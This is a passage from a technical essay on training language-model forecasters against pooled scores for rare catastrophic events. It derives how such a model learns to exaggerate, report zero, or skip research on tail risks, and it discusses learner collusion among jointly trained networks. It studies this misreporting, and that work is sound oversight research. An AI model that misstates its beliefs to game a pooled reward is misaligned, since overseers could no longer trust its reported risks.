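For a rare event, the two starting points move the pooled forecast in opposite directions. In the running example, extremizing the logarithmic pool of 0.45% by a factor of √3 away from 50% lowers it to 0.009%. The same factor applied away from a prior of 0.1% raises it to 1.3%, and a factor of 2 would restore the model's original 2%. Even without pooling, extremizing by √3 away from 50% lowers that 2% to 0.12%, almost the same as the consensus.

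*AIA Forecaster* extremizes because language models tend to hedge toward 50%. On its test questions, this improved the Brier score of an average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The average gain of 0.0064 is about 18 times the expected loss from lowering a correct 2% forecast to 0.12%. An overseer could therefore worsen every tail forecast in a mixed set of questions and still see the overall score improve.

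One of the paper's examples of hedging shows how hard it is to tell excess caution from a justified allowance for a rare outcome. A model was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It estimated a roughly 0.13% chance per week that the record would fall, added an allowance for a record swim at the Paris pool and other unknowns, and gave a 97% chance that Cielo would keep the record, which he did. The correction, applied to this forecast alone, would cut the chance of a new record from 3% to 0.24%, which is less than the 0.6% or so that the weekly rate implies over the month without any allowance for Paris.

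### Why overseers average anyway

Individual forecasts from language models are noisy because the same model can miss an article on one run and find it on the next, or start from a poor base rate. *AIA Forecaster* measured the benefit of averaging on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark built from prediction markets and public datasets. A single forecast scored 0.1182 (lower is better). With ten forecasts per question, the mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and the trimmed mean 0.1142. Averaging clearly helped, but the three pooling rules scored within 0.0004 of each other, even though the choice of rule can change the forecast from 0.29% to 0.10% in the example with nine peers.

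Shrinking toward a consensus can help for the same reason. Suppose that the model's report misses the true probability by a random error with standard deviation s, and that the consensus misses it by a fixed amount d. The expected squared error of the linear pool is

(1 − λ)²s² + λ²d²,

which is smallest at λ = s²/(s² + d²). If the truth in the running example is 2%, the consensus is off by 1.9 percentage points. Equal weights are then best only if the model's own reports typically miss by 1.9 points too. If they miss by half a point, the best weight on the consensus is about 6%.

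An overseer doesn't know d for any single question and has to estimate one weight from many questions. *AIA Forecaster* estimated a weight for combining its system's forecasts with market prices. It took 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology and forecast each at five dates, which makes 1,610 questions but only 322 outcomes. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The best blend put about a third of the weight on the system (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's forecasts contained information that the market prices lacked, even though the market was more accurate overall.

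The right weight depends heavily on the questions. On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, the same method put 87% of the weight on the system, and the blend scored slightly worse than the system alone (0.079 against 0.075).

An overseer can learn little about rare events from either weight. When a regression sets the weight by minimizing squared error, each question's influence is proportional to the squared gap between model and market, so a disagreement between 60% and 40% has about 110 times the influence of one between 2% and 0.1%. The scores also suggest that open questions dominated the comparison, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.02 on a set of 2% events. If an overseer still applied the one-third weight to the running example, the linear pool would give 0.73%.

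ForecastBench includes some questions about rare, severe outcomes, such as whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. But a few questions like this can't show whether pooling improves forecasts of such outcomes.

### Crowds of language models

If nine peers make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent forecasters. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, using five models and 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models and averaged the forecasts in each combination. The best combination had two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

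The study then removed each member in turn and found the best team without it. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, and removing the fine-tuned model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but it helped the team because its forecasts differed from the rest. The study has no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

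This is a reason to give an unusual model more weight than it would get if every model counted equally. However, the study could not test that idea on rare events, because Aitchison and colleagues clipped every pooled forecast to between 5% and 95%. Pooled forecasts of 0.1%, 1.05% and 2% would all become 5%.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared pooling rules more directly. Fifteen language models estimated probabilities for 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market, without searching the internet. The main comparison used the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The linear pool scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, and the logarithmic pool did worse than both. But Neyman cites earlier work on real-world forecasts in which logarithmic pooling usually beat linear pooling.

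Douven's crowd was weak, which probably explains some of the difference. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so the models were confidently wrong too often, and the linear pool tends to moderate confident forecasts more than the logarithmic pool does. A logistic regression with weights learned from 160 earlier questions did much better, scoring 0.241, lower than any single model. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the crowd's, and the weights had almost no relation to the models' individual accuracy.

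Learned weights of this kind may not carry over to rare events, because 44 of the 94 questions resolved yes. One simple formula, which passes the difference between two models' probabilities through a logistic curve, scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression. But the difference can't fall below −1, so the formula can never produce a probability under about 27%, which makes it useless for forecasting a rare catastrophe.

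### When to discard an outlier

Extreme forecasts are often mistakes, so some pooling methods suppress them. The method in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) gives a forecaster less weight the further its forecast is from the centre of the crowd, while pulling the weights toward values based on past performance. It beat its benchmarks on Walmart sales and macroeconomic indicators.

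Those forecasts are of ordinary quantities, but the same rule would give a lone warning very little weight. If the centre is the simple mean and there is no adjustment for past performance, each forecast's weight is inversely proportional to its squared distance from the mean. In the pool of ten, the model's 2% is nine times as far from the mean as each peer's 0.1%, so it gets 1/81 of a peer's weight, or about 1/730 of the total. A strong track record could restore some of that weight, but few models will have a track record on catastrophes.

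*AIA Forecaster* handles disagreement better, by investigating it. A language model asked to read and combine ten forecasts gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean's 0.1140. A supervisor model was then used to identify where the forecasts disagreed and search for evidence to settle the disagreements. Its answer replaced the mean only if it reported high confidence, and this version scored 0.1125. In the running example, such a search might find the evidence behind the 2%, which could raise the pooled forecast all the way to 2%, but the supervisor would first have to treat a gap of 1.9 percentage points as worth investigating.

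Researchers have measured how much pooling improves real tail forecasts in finance, where moderately rare losses happen often enough to study. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (Taylor and Wang, 2025) combines up to 90 methods for forecasting large daily losses on six stock indices. Value-at-risk here is the return that the market should fall below on only 2.5% of days, and expected shortfall is the average return on those days. In the pool of 90, trimmed means were among the most accurate ways to combine the forecasts. A pool of six methods chosen for their diversity was more accurate, and it did best when weights reflected past performance.

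So pooling can improve tail forecasts, and even trimming can help. But a loss with a 2.5% chance of occurring each day should occur on about 45 of the 1,800 test days for each index, and Taylor and Wang used another 1,800 days of past data to set the weights and the amount of trimming. An overseer pooling forecasts of a catastrophe has no comparable record, so they must decide whether to discard the highest forecast without knowing how often such forecasts have been right.

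## What a model is paid to report when its pooled forecast is scored

Under pooled scoring, the overseer trains the model on the score of the pooled forecast, q. The model's best report is the one that brings q closest to its belief, and that report may be far from the belief itself. Suppose for now that the consensus stays fixed and that the model has learned both c and λ.

### Compensation in a linear pool

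The expected Brier penalty on the pooled forecast is (q − b)² + b(1 − b), which is smallest at q = b. Substituting q = (1 − λ)r + λc and solving for r gives

r* = (b − λc)/(1 − λ).

In the running example, r* = (2% − 0.05%)/0.5 = 3.9%. The model reports almost twice the risk it estimates, and averaging brings the pooled forecast back down to 2%. An overseer who wanted pooling to pull the forecast toward the model's peers gets no such effect, because the higher report offsets it. If the overseer instead scores the report before pooling, the report is right, at 2%, but the pooled forecast is too low, at 1.05%.

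The formula holds for every strictly proper score on a yes-or-no event because the expected penalty grows as q moves away from b in either direction. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, prove the corresponding result for the Brier score with any number of outcomes. They also cite Friedman's 1983 observation that experts with a reputation to build may overstate outcomes they expect the consensus to understate. Pooled scoring creates a similar incentive even when no reputation is at stake.

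*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general version of the problem. Each participant reports a number, a fixed background term is added to a weighted sum of the reports, and each participant tries to bring the total close to a private target. Pooled scoring under the Brier score is the case with one participant, where the consensus supplies the background term and the participant's belief is the target. Li and colleagues show that the exaggeration factor is one divided by the participant's weight, here 1/(1 − λ). A one-point rise in belief therefore raises the best report by two points at λ = 0.5 and by ten points at λ = 0.9.

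A model with little weight must therefore exaggerate greatly. In the pool of ten, where nine peers report 0.1%, its best report is 19.1%. Once λ exceeds about 0.981, even a report of 100% leaves the pooled forecast below 2%. Rules that give outliers less weight can easily push λ past this threshold. If weights are inversely proportional to the squared distance from the mean, the lone model has about 1/730 of the total weight however high it reports. Its best report is then 100%, which raises the pooled forecast to only 0.24%.

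But the reward for compensating on a rare event is small. Honest reporting worsens the expected Brier score by λ²(b − c)², or 0.00009 in the running example. By the two-standard-error test used earlier, showing that a report of 3.9% scores better than a report of 2% would take about 3,500 questions, including about 70 that end in catastrophe. If the model believes 50% and the consensus is 30%, the loss from honesty is about 110 times as large. A model would probably learn to exaggerate its disagreements on open questions like this one, and might then carry the habit over to rare events.

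### Beliefs that all earn a report of zero

If the model's belief is instead 0.1% and its peers report 2%, the formula gives −1.8%, which is not a probability. The model's best report is then zero. The peers' share still keeps the pooled forecast at λc = 1%, which is as close as it can get to the model's belief.

The same is true of every belief below λc. A model that puts the risk at 0.9% and a model that puts it at one in a million both do best by reporting zero, and both get a pooled forecast of 1%. Telling such risks apart cannot raise the reward. Just above λc, the best report rises with the belief, from 1% for a belief of 1.5% to 2% for a belief of 2%.

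This zero-report region depends on how high the peers' forecasts are. In the original example λc is only 0.05%, so the model's 2% is well outside the region. The region matters most when the peers overestimate a danger and the model has evidence that it is small. It also makes the raw reports dangerous to reuse, because if the overseer later put these zeros into a logarithmic pool, the pooled probability would be zero even if every other forecaster had warned of the danger.

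Forecasts with several outcomes complicate the cut-off, because the reports must still sum to one. Under the log score, the best report for outcome j is

r_j = max(0, (k·b_j − λc_j)/(1 − λ)),

where k is the number that makes the reports sum to one. It equals 1 if no outcome hits the cut-off and is smaller otherwise. Suppose that λ = 0.5 and that the peers worry about a moderate disaster while the model worries about a catastrophe:

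| Outcome | Belief | Consensus | Best report | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 97.5% | 95.9% | 96.16% | 96.03% |
| Moderate disaster | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 2.00% |
| Catastrophe | 2.0% | 0.1% | 3.84% | 1.97% |

Because the peers report 4% for the moderate disaster, the pool gives it at least 2%, which is 1.5 points more than the model believes. The probabilities of the other two outcomes must therefore fall by 1.5 points in total. Under the log score, the best pooled forecast lowers them in proportion, so the catastrophe loses only 0.03 points. Under the Brier score, it lowers each by 0.75 points, so the model's best report for the catastrophe is 2.4% and the pooled forecast is 1.25%. The peers' overestimate of one danger thus lowers the pooled probability of another, and does so much more under the Brier score.

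### Compensation in a logarithmic pool

A logarithmic pool averages log-odds, so the model has to compensate on that scale. The belief of 2% has log-odds of −3.9 and the consensus has log-odds of −6.9. With equal weights, the report must be as far above −3.9 as the consensus is below it, at about −0.9, which is a probability of 29%. In general,

r*/(1 − r*) = (b/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − λ)) × ((1 − c)/c)^(λ/(1 − λ)).

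The required report rises very fast with the weight on the consensus:

| Weight on the consensus, λ | Best report, linear pool | Best report, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 7.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 19.1% | 99.99999999% |

At λ = 0.9, a model that assigns a catastrophe a 2% chance would have to report it as nearly certain. A reader who didn't know about the pooling would be badly misled.

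Under a logarithmic pool, the best report is above zero whenever the model's belief and the consensus are both above zero. With the numbers swapped, the best report is about 0.005%, and it falls as the model's belief falls. The same holds with several outcomes, where the best report for each is proportional to (b_j/c_j^λ)^(1/(1 − λ)). In the three-outcome example, the best report is about 29% for the catastrophe and about 0.04% for the moderate disaster, and the pooled forecast then matches the model's beliefs exactly.

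If the consensus is exactly zero, the pooled forecast is zero for any report below 100%. At 100%, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. In a linear pool with the same consensus, a report of 4% would bring the pooled forecast back to 2%.

The stake function that Neyman and Roughgarden use to match pools to scores explains the difference. If g(r) is the stake, their pool sets g(q) to the weighted average of g(r) and g(c), so full compensation requires

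g(r*) = (g(b) − λg(c))/(1 − λ).

The Brier stake ranges only from −1 to 1, and the right-hand side of the equation can fall outside that range, which creates the zero-report region. The log stake can take any real value, so some report always satisfies the equation.

### How hard the reward pushes near zero

Training moves a model toward its best report in small steps, so a model that reports almost nothing for a real danger will recover quickly only if the reward rises steeply near r = 0. Under the log score, the expected reward is b ln q + (1 − b) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to the report is:

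| Pooling | Slope | As r approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | b/r − (1 − b)/(1 − r) | Grows without limit |
| Linear | (1 − λ)(b/q − (1 − b)/(1 − q)) | Stays finite |
| Logarithmic | (1 − λ)(b − q)/(r(1 − r)) | Grows without limit if c is above zero |

In the linear pool, q never falls below λc, so the upward push is at most (1 − λ)b/(λc). In the running example this limit is 20, and an offsetting term of about 0.5 reduces it to 19.5. At a report of one in a million, the slope is about 20,000 without pooling and about 10,000 with a logarithmic pool. If b and c are swapped, the linear pool's upward push is at most 0.05 and the offsetting term is still about 0.5, so training pushes the report down to zero. If the consensus in a logarithmic pool is zero, no report changes the pooled forecast, so the slope is also zero.

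Under the Brier score, the slope is finite even without pooling. It is 0.04 at a report of zero, and linear pooling roughly halves it.

Many neural networks compute a probability from log-odds, and training adjusts the log-odds. This multiplies each slope by r(1 − r), which removes the infinities but makes the linear pool look worse:

| Current report | No pooling | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
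|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.019 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 0.01% | 0.020 | 0.0018 | 0.0098 |
| 0.0001% | 0.020 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, derive the corresponding gradients for classifiers trained on their combined output. If the group averages probabilities, each member's correction after an event is proportional to its share of the sum of the members' probabilities for that event. A member that gave the event almost no probability therefore learns very little when it happens. If the group instead averages raw scores, which amounts to logarithmic pooling, every member gets the same correction.

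A language model that writes its forecast as text learns instead from differences in reward among the reports it samples. If it samples both 0.1% and 0.01% in the running example, the higher report's average reward is greater by 0.045 without pooling, 0.022 with a logarithmic pool and 0.012 with a linear pool. Pooling weakens this signal too, but by much less than the slopes suggest.

### Medians and honest reports

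The median of the pool of ten is 0.1% whatever the model reports. Reports of 0%, 2% and 100% all earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by compensating for the other forecasts, and an honest report earns no more than any other.

A model's report can change the median if its peers disagree. Suppose that four peers report 0.1%, four report 3%, and the model is the ninth forecaster. If it reports anything between those figures, its report becomes the median. If its own estimate is 2%, it should therefore report exactly 2%. If its estimate is 5%, any report of 3% or more gives a median of 3%, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

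The protection disappears if the overseer averages the middle two of an even number of forecasts. With two forecasts, the median is their midpoint, which is a linear pool, so the best report in the running example is again 3.9%. The overseer can avoid this by always taking the lower of the middle two, or always the upper.

Averages and medians of ratings differ in the same way. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), an evaluator who thinks the right rating is 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4 by misreporting, but the median stays at 6.

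*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends this property to whole distributions over ordered outcomes, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic. Let P(a) be the probability a forecaster gives to a toll of at most a. A pooling rule is level-strategyproof if, at every threshold a, no misreport can bring the pooled probability closer to the forecaster's P(a). For instance, if P(a) is below the pooled value, no misreport can lower that value.

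Laraki and Varloot prove that every level-strategyproof rule that treats forecasters equally is a kind of median. At each threshold, it takes the median of the n forecasts and n + 1 "phantom voters", which are values the overseer sets in advance. Under any of these rules, no report beats an honest one if a forecaster's loss is the distance between the pooled cumulative distribution and the forecaster's own. This includes squared distance summed over thresholds with any weights. Expected CRPS equals such a loss plus a constant that no report affects, so the result covers models trained on the CRPS or its threshold-weighted version. A weighted average is level-strategyproof only if one forecaster has all the weight.

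The choice of phantom voters determines how a lone warning affects the pooled forecast. Laraki and Varloot's "middlemost" rule takes the ordinary median at each threshold, so the warning has no effect. Their most cautious rule takes the highest reported risk at each threshold. The "proportional-cumulative" rule falls between these and places the phantom voters at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n, which in the pool of ten means 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The median of these nine phantoms, nine reports of 0.1% and one report of 2% is 2%. The pooled forecast therefore matches the lone warning, and the model that gave it has no reason to exaggerate.

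False alarms get through as well. If one malfunctioning model reports 5%, the pooled forecast is 5%, compared with 0.59% in a linear pool. A report of 90% raises it only to 10%, because one forecaster in ten can never push the pooled forecast above 10%. If nine peers report 2%, any lower report leaves the pooled forecast at 2%, so the model gains nothing by distinguishing a 1.5% risk from a 0.1% risk. A linear pool of the same ten forecasts does little better, because the model's best report is zero whenever it believes the risk is below 1.8%.

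Laraki and Varloot prove that if the outcomes form a continuous range, any level-strategyproof rule that accepts every unanimous forecast can assign zero probability to some outcomes that at least one forecaster considers possible. These rules also require outcomes to have a natural order. For unordered outcomes, an overseer might use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. But *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves that in two or more dimensions, a participant's relative gain from misreporting has no upper limit.

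Under a strategyproof rule, no report earns a model more than the honest one, but the model may still have no reason to work out what its honest report would be. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) shows a related problem in voting. When people can choose whether to take part, those whose votes would not change the median drop out. Under the paper's tie-breaking rule, this continues until only the lowest voter remains, so the vote collects almost no information even though nobody had a reason to lie. A model in a median pool can't drop out, but it can report 0.1% without searching for evidence and earn the same reward as if it had searched.

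### When the consensus is hidden or the rules change

The formulas so far apply when the model knows the consensus, c. If it doesn't, Li and colleagues show that only the expected value of c matters for a linear pool under the Brier score, so the model can use that value in place of c. Under the log score, uncertainty about c raises the best report slightly. If c is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the best report for a belief of 2% is 3.0% under the Brier score and about 3.2% under the log score.

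A model that overestimates the consensus can lower its report when it should raise it. Suppose it expects the consensus to be 5% when it is really 0.1%. Since λ × 5% is greater than the model's own estimate of 2%, its best report is zero. The pooled forecast is then 0.05%, far below the 1.05% that an honest report would have produced. A model that treats a question about a catastrophe like an ordinary open question could make this mistake. If the model expects its peers to agree with it on average, the formula gives r* = b, so it reports honestly. It therefore exaggerates a tail risk only if it can tell that its peers will underestimate that risk.

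Clipping limits how far the model can compensate. The range from 0.001 to 0.999 used in some forecasting systems allows a report of 3.9% or 29%, but not the report that a logarithmic pool requires at λ = 0.9. The model would report 99.9%, and the pooled forecast would still be only 0.40%. With a logarithmic pool, λ = 0.5 and a consensus of 2%, the lower limit also means that the model should report 0.1% for every belief below about 0.45%. Clipping the pooled forecast is worse. If the overseer clips it at 5%, as Aitchison and colleagues did in their study of AI crowds, every report up to 9.9% gets the same reward in the running example.

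The overseer may also change λ. A model with a belief of 2%, trained at λ = 0.5, reports 3.9%. If the overseer later stops pooling and publishes that report, the published risk is nearly double the belief. If the overseer instead raises λ to 0.9, the pooled forecast is 0.48%, about a quarter of the belief. With a logarithmic pool at λ = 0.5, dropping the consensus would turn the same 2% belief into a published forecast of 29%.

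If the overseer varies λ during training and the model can't tell which value applies, it has to compromise. Li and colleagues leave uncertainty about the weights to future work, but the Brier case is simple to solve. Writing u for 1 − λ, the model's share of the pool, the best report is

r* = c + (b − c) × E[u]/E[u²].

If half the questions use λ = 0.5 and the other half use no pooling, the ratio is 0.75/0.625 = 1.2. The best report is then 2.4%, compared with 3.9% when the overseer always pools.

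### When peers compensate too

If the overseer also trains the peers on the pooled forecast, the consensus is no longer fixed. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) studies people with different biases whose reports are averaged. Each person exaggerates, the others exaggerate in the opposite direction to offset it, and this would continue forever without limits on what people can report. With limits, many different beliefs lead to the same extreme report, so the differences between them are lost. If the limits are narrower than the range of what people privately know, widening them helps in the cases the paper analyses.

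The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) is a practical example. This interest-rate benchmark was a trimmed mean of estimates from large banks, and charges that banks had manipulated it ended in huge settlements. Trimming removes the most extreme reports but not the incentive to misreport, because a report that survives the trimming still moves the average.

In the equilibrium that Li and colleagues derive, all but at most one of the forecasters with distinct beliefs report 0 or 1. The exception, if there is one, gets a pooled forecast equal to its own belief. In the running example, with a single peer that believes 0.1%, the peer reports 0, the model reports 4%, and the pooled forecast is 2%. With nine such peers, the model reports 20% and the pooled forecast is still 2%. An overseer who looked at the individual reports would find nine zeros and a figure ten times the model's actual belief.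 For rare events, the most worried forecaster sets the pooled forecast, but can't raise it above its own weight in the pool. The proportional-cumulative gives the same pooled forecast from honest reports.

The outcome changes if forecasters know only their own beliefs. Li and colleagues analyze a case where each forecaster's belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With ten equally weighted forecasters, the best report is 0 for every belief below 45% and 1 for every belief above 55%. A forecaster that believes the probability is 2% reports 0 because it expects the others' reports to average 50%. Real beliefs about catastrophes are much lower than in this case, but an overseer who trains a group mainly on open questions could teach it something close to this strategy.

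### When the consensus contains copies of the model

Many peer averages include other runs of the same model. If copies make up a share s of the consensus, changing how the model reports also moves the consensus, so other forecasters have a combined weight of only λ(1 − s). With λ = 0.5 and half the peers as copies, that weight is 0.25 and the model's best report falls from 3.9% to 2.6%. If all the peers are copies, the best report is its honest estimate of 2%.

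Training may not settle there if the overseer updates the consensus only between rounds. Suppose that all the peers are copies of the model, that they start at 0.1%, and that the model trains fully against that figure. It learns to report 3.9%, which becomes the next consensus. The best report against 3.9% is 0.1%, so the reports alternate between the two figures. Smaller training steps or more frequent consensus updates would damp the swings.

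If the copies can drift apart, they can earn the full reward without any of them being right. A pair that reports 0% and 4% has the same average as a pair that reports 2% and 2%. Jeffares and colleagues found that neural networks behave this way when developers train them on their average output. They call this learner collusion. Members shift their outputs in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel in the average. On four regression datasets, constant offsets of this kind typically explained around half of the apparent diversity among jointly trained members. Removing some members at random sharply increased the remaining group's error, because the offsets no longer cancelled.

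Joint training also made the combined output less accurate than separate training did for all eight network designs tested on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. A group of five ResNet-18 networks classified 62.7% of test images correctly after joint training and 68.1% after separate training. The problems mostly appeared when the group's score made up nearly all of the training objective, so giving each member some reward for its own accuracy largely prevented them. These experiments show that training on an average can make a network's output differ from its best estimate. They don't show how much a forecaster would exaggerate a 2% risk against a fixed consensus, because they used ordinary images and numbers and every member was learning at once.

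## Whether the model still gains from studying the tail

A model that reports 3.9% for a 2% risk is exaggerating, but it has still estimated the risk correctly. An overseer should worry more about a model that never estimates the risk because copying the consensus of 0.1% brings almost as much reward. The value of tail information is the reward a model can expect to gain by basing its forecast on the tail probability instead of copying the consensus. Training encourages research into a rare outcome only if this value outweighs the effort the research takes.

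### The value of knowing the risk

If the overseer applies the Brier score to the model's own report, the value of tail information is (b − c)², the expected loss from reporting c instead of b. In the running example it is 0.00036.

Under pooled scoring with a linear pool, a copied report leaves the pooled forecast at c, so copying earns the same as before. If the model knows b and compensates, the pooled forecast equals b and the value is again (b − c)². If the model knows b and reports it honestly, the pooled forecast misses b by λ(b − c), and the value is

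(b − c)² − λ²(b − c)² = (1 − λ²)(b − c)².

An honest model thus keeps 75% of the value at λ = 0.5 and 19% at λ = 0.9. These shares are larger than the model's weight in the pool because squared error falls fastest when the forecast first moves away from a wrong consensus. If the overseer pools only half the questions, at λ = 0.5, and the model can't tell which, the best compromise forecast keeps 90%.

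Under the log score, the loss depends on the pool. An honest model in the running example keeps these shares of the value:

| Weight on the consensus, λ | Brier score, linear pool | Log score, linear pool | Log score, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 92% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 47% | 14% |

Compensation can't always restore the rest of the value. If the overseer takes the median of ten forecasts, the lone model's report changes nothing, so studying the tail has no value. If the overseer weights forecasts by their inverse squared distance from the mean, even a report of 100% recovers only 14% of the value. If the peers report 2% when the risk is 0.1%, a linear pool with equal weights preserves 78% of the value, but all of that comes from learning that the risk is below 1%.

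All these figures describe a question on which there is something to find. Before doing the research, the model can't know that. Suppose that research uncovers evidence for a 2% risk on one question in twenty and shows that there is no risk on the other nineteen. The average is 0.1%, so the consensus is right on average. The expected value of the research under the Brier score is then

0.05 × 0.019² + 0.95 × 0.001² = 0.000019,

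a nineteenth of the earlier figure. Research that moves an open question from 50% to either 40% or 60% is worth 0.01, about 530 times as much. Under the log score the open question is worth only about seven times as much as the tail question, so the choice of score can matter more than the choice of λ.

### What effort costs a model in training

A developer may explicitly subtract a small penalty for each search or for long reasoning. If the penalty for researching a question is 0.00001, the tail research in the last example is worthwhile without pooling. An honest model still gains from it at λ = 0.5, where it is worth 0.000014, but not at λ = 0.9, where it is worth 0.0000036. The break-even weight is about 0.69. Researching the open question is worth 0.0019 even at λ = 0.9, far more than the penalty, so the model would keep researching open questions after it had stopped researching rare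 outcomes. A penalty for drifting from a reference model has a similar effect if research requires new behaviour.

Representing rare events also takes up network capacity that could be used for something else. *EVEREST* (2026) describes a system for forecasting rare events in time series that adds a term for extreme values to its training loss. The term's stated purpose is to shift both capacity and gradient signal toward the tail. This supports the idea that learning the tail leaves less of both for ordinary cases, but it doesn't show how much capacity a rare event needs.

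If the model reports honestly, a linear pool multiplies the Brier value of every question by the same factor, 1 − λ². The tail therefore keeps its share of the total, which makes competition between questions less of a problem for pooled scoring. A developer could offset the smaller rewards by training with larger steps.

Pooling makes the reward smaller but easier to detect. At λ = 0.5, the average advantage of an honest, informed report over a copied one falls to 75% of its unpooled value, while the random variation in that advantage falls to 50%. By the two-standard-error test used earlier, the advantage becomes detectable after about 390 questions, compared with 870 without pooling. At λ = 0.9, it takes about 240. Pooled scoring therefore discourages research mainly through penalties that don't shrink with the reward, such as a penalty on reasoning length.

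### Scores that reward research

Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, point out that a proper score may give a forecaster too little reward for the research behind its belief, and that the size of this reward varies greatly among proper scores.

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the proper score that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to do research. In their model, the forecaster either keeps its prior belief or does research to get a better-informed one. The score must stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise the designer could make the incentive arbitrarily strong by scaling up the rewards. Under a proper score, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of its belief. Research spreads the possible beliefs out around the prior, so the forecaster gains more from it if the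 function bends sharply there. The best function is V-shaped, with its point at the prior.

With a prior of 0.1%, one version of this rule amounts to a choice between two bets. A forecaster who reports more than 0.1% scores 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports less scores about 0.001 if the catastrophe doesn't happen and 0 if it does. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.1%, the two bets have the same expected score. If it believes the probability is 2%, the bet on catastrophe has an expected score of 0.020 and the bet against it 0.001. Averaged over the twenty questions above, research raises the expected score by 0.00095 under this rule, 50 times as much as under the Brier score.

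That advantage is smaller than it looks. The rule rewards the model for learning which side of 0.1% the risk is on, but reports of 2% and 50% earn the same reward. Adding a strictly proper score with a small weight makes the exact figure matter, but only slightly. The rewards are also noisier. At a true risk of 2%, it takes about 220 questions to show that betting on catastrophe is better, a quarter of the number needed under the Brier score. So the rule makes the gain from studying the tail fifty times larger relative to a fixed amount of effort, but it reduces the number of questions needed only by a factor of four.

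The designer also has to know the prior. In consensus training, the consensus is a natural choice for the prior, because the rule would then reward a model for finding out that the consensus is wrong. If the designer doesn't know the prior, the Brier score is a reasonable choice. Li, Hartline and colleagues prove that, across all cases where the best tailored rule would offer the same incentive, no bounded proper score can guarantee more than 32 times the incentive that the Brier score guarantees. Liu and Saona find that the best rule for two outcomes still divides reports at the prior if the forecaster dislikes risk.

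Averaging scores over many questions can further weaken the incentive to do research. If there are n questions and research has a 1/n chance of settling each one, Li, Hartline and colleagues show that averaging separate scores shrinks the incentive in proportion to 1/n. The incentive doesn't shrink as questions are added if the forecaster can instead do the research and then choose which question counts. A model that found a warning on only one question could then have its whole score depend on that question.

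Research often comes in small amounts, so a model can do less of it without stopping. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study a forecaster who must predict tomorrow's flip of a coin with an unknown chance of heads, p. Today the forecaster can flip the coin as often as it likes, at a price of k per flip. For low prices, and if p isn't extremely close to 0 or 1, the number of flips it buys is about

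√(p(1 − p)ω(p)/(2k)),

where ω is the weight function introduced earlier. Under the log score, p(1 − p)ω(p) equals 1, so the forecaster buys the same number of flips whatever the probability. Under the Brier score, it buys only 28% as many for a 2% coin as for a fair one, and 6% as many for a 0.1% coin. Even an equal number of flips gives a much rougher idea of a small probability in relative terms, because a 2% coin comes up heads only once in 50 flips.

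The same reasoning applies to an honest model in a linear pool. Pooling multiplies the Brier weight by 1 − λ², so it multiplies the number of flips by √(1 − λ²). The model would make 87% as many flips at λ = 0.5 and 44% as many at λ = 0.9, and its typical errors would grow by about 7% and 51%, respectively. If a model can vary its effort in this way, pooled scoring makes its tail estimates less precise. A model that must instead choose whether to run a single demanding search may skip it altogether.

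Neyman and colleagues also rank scores by the average error they lead to when flips take little effort. On a scale where the best possible score rates 1, the log score rates 0.97 and the Brier score 0.905. This ranking treats every chance of heads as equally likely, so coins with a chance below 2% make up only a fiftieth of the cases, and the gap is weak evidence about rare events. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, limit the average payment instead of each payment, which makes the log score eligible. They find the log score best for a forecaster who learns from repeated coin flips, and the Brier score best for a broader class of estimates from large samples. Counting near misses to estimate the risk of an accident resembles flipping a coin, so their result favours the log score for that task.

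### Leaving the research to someone else

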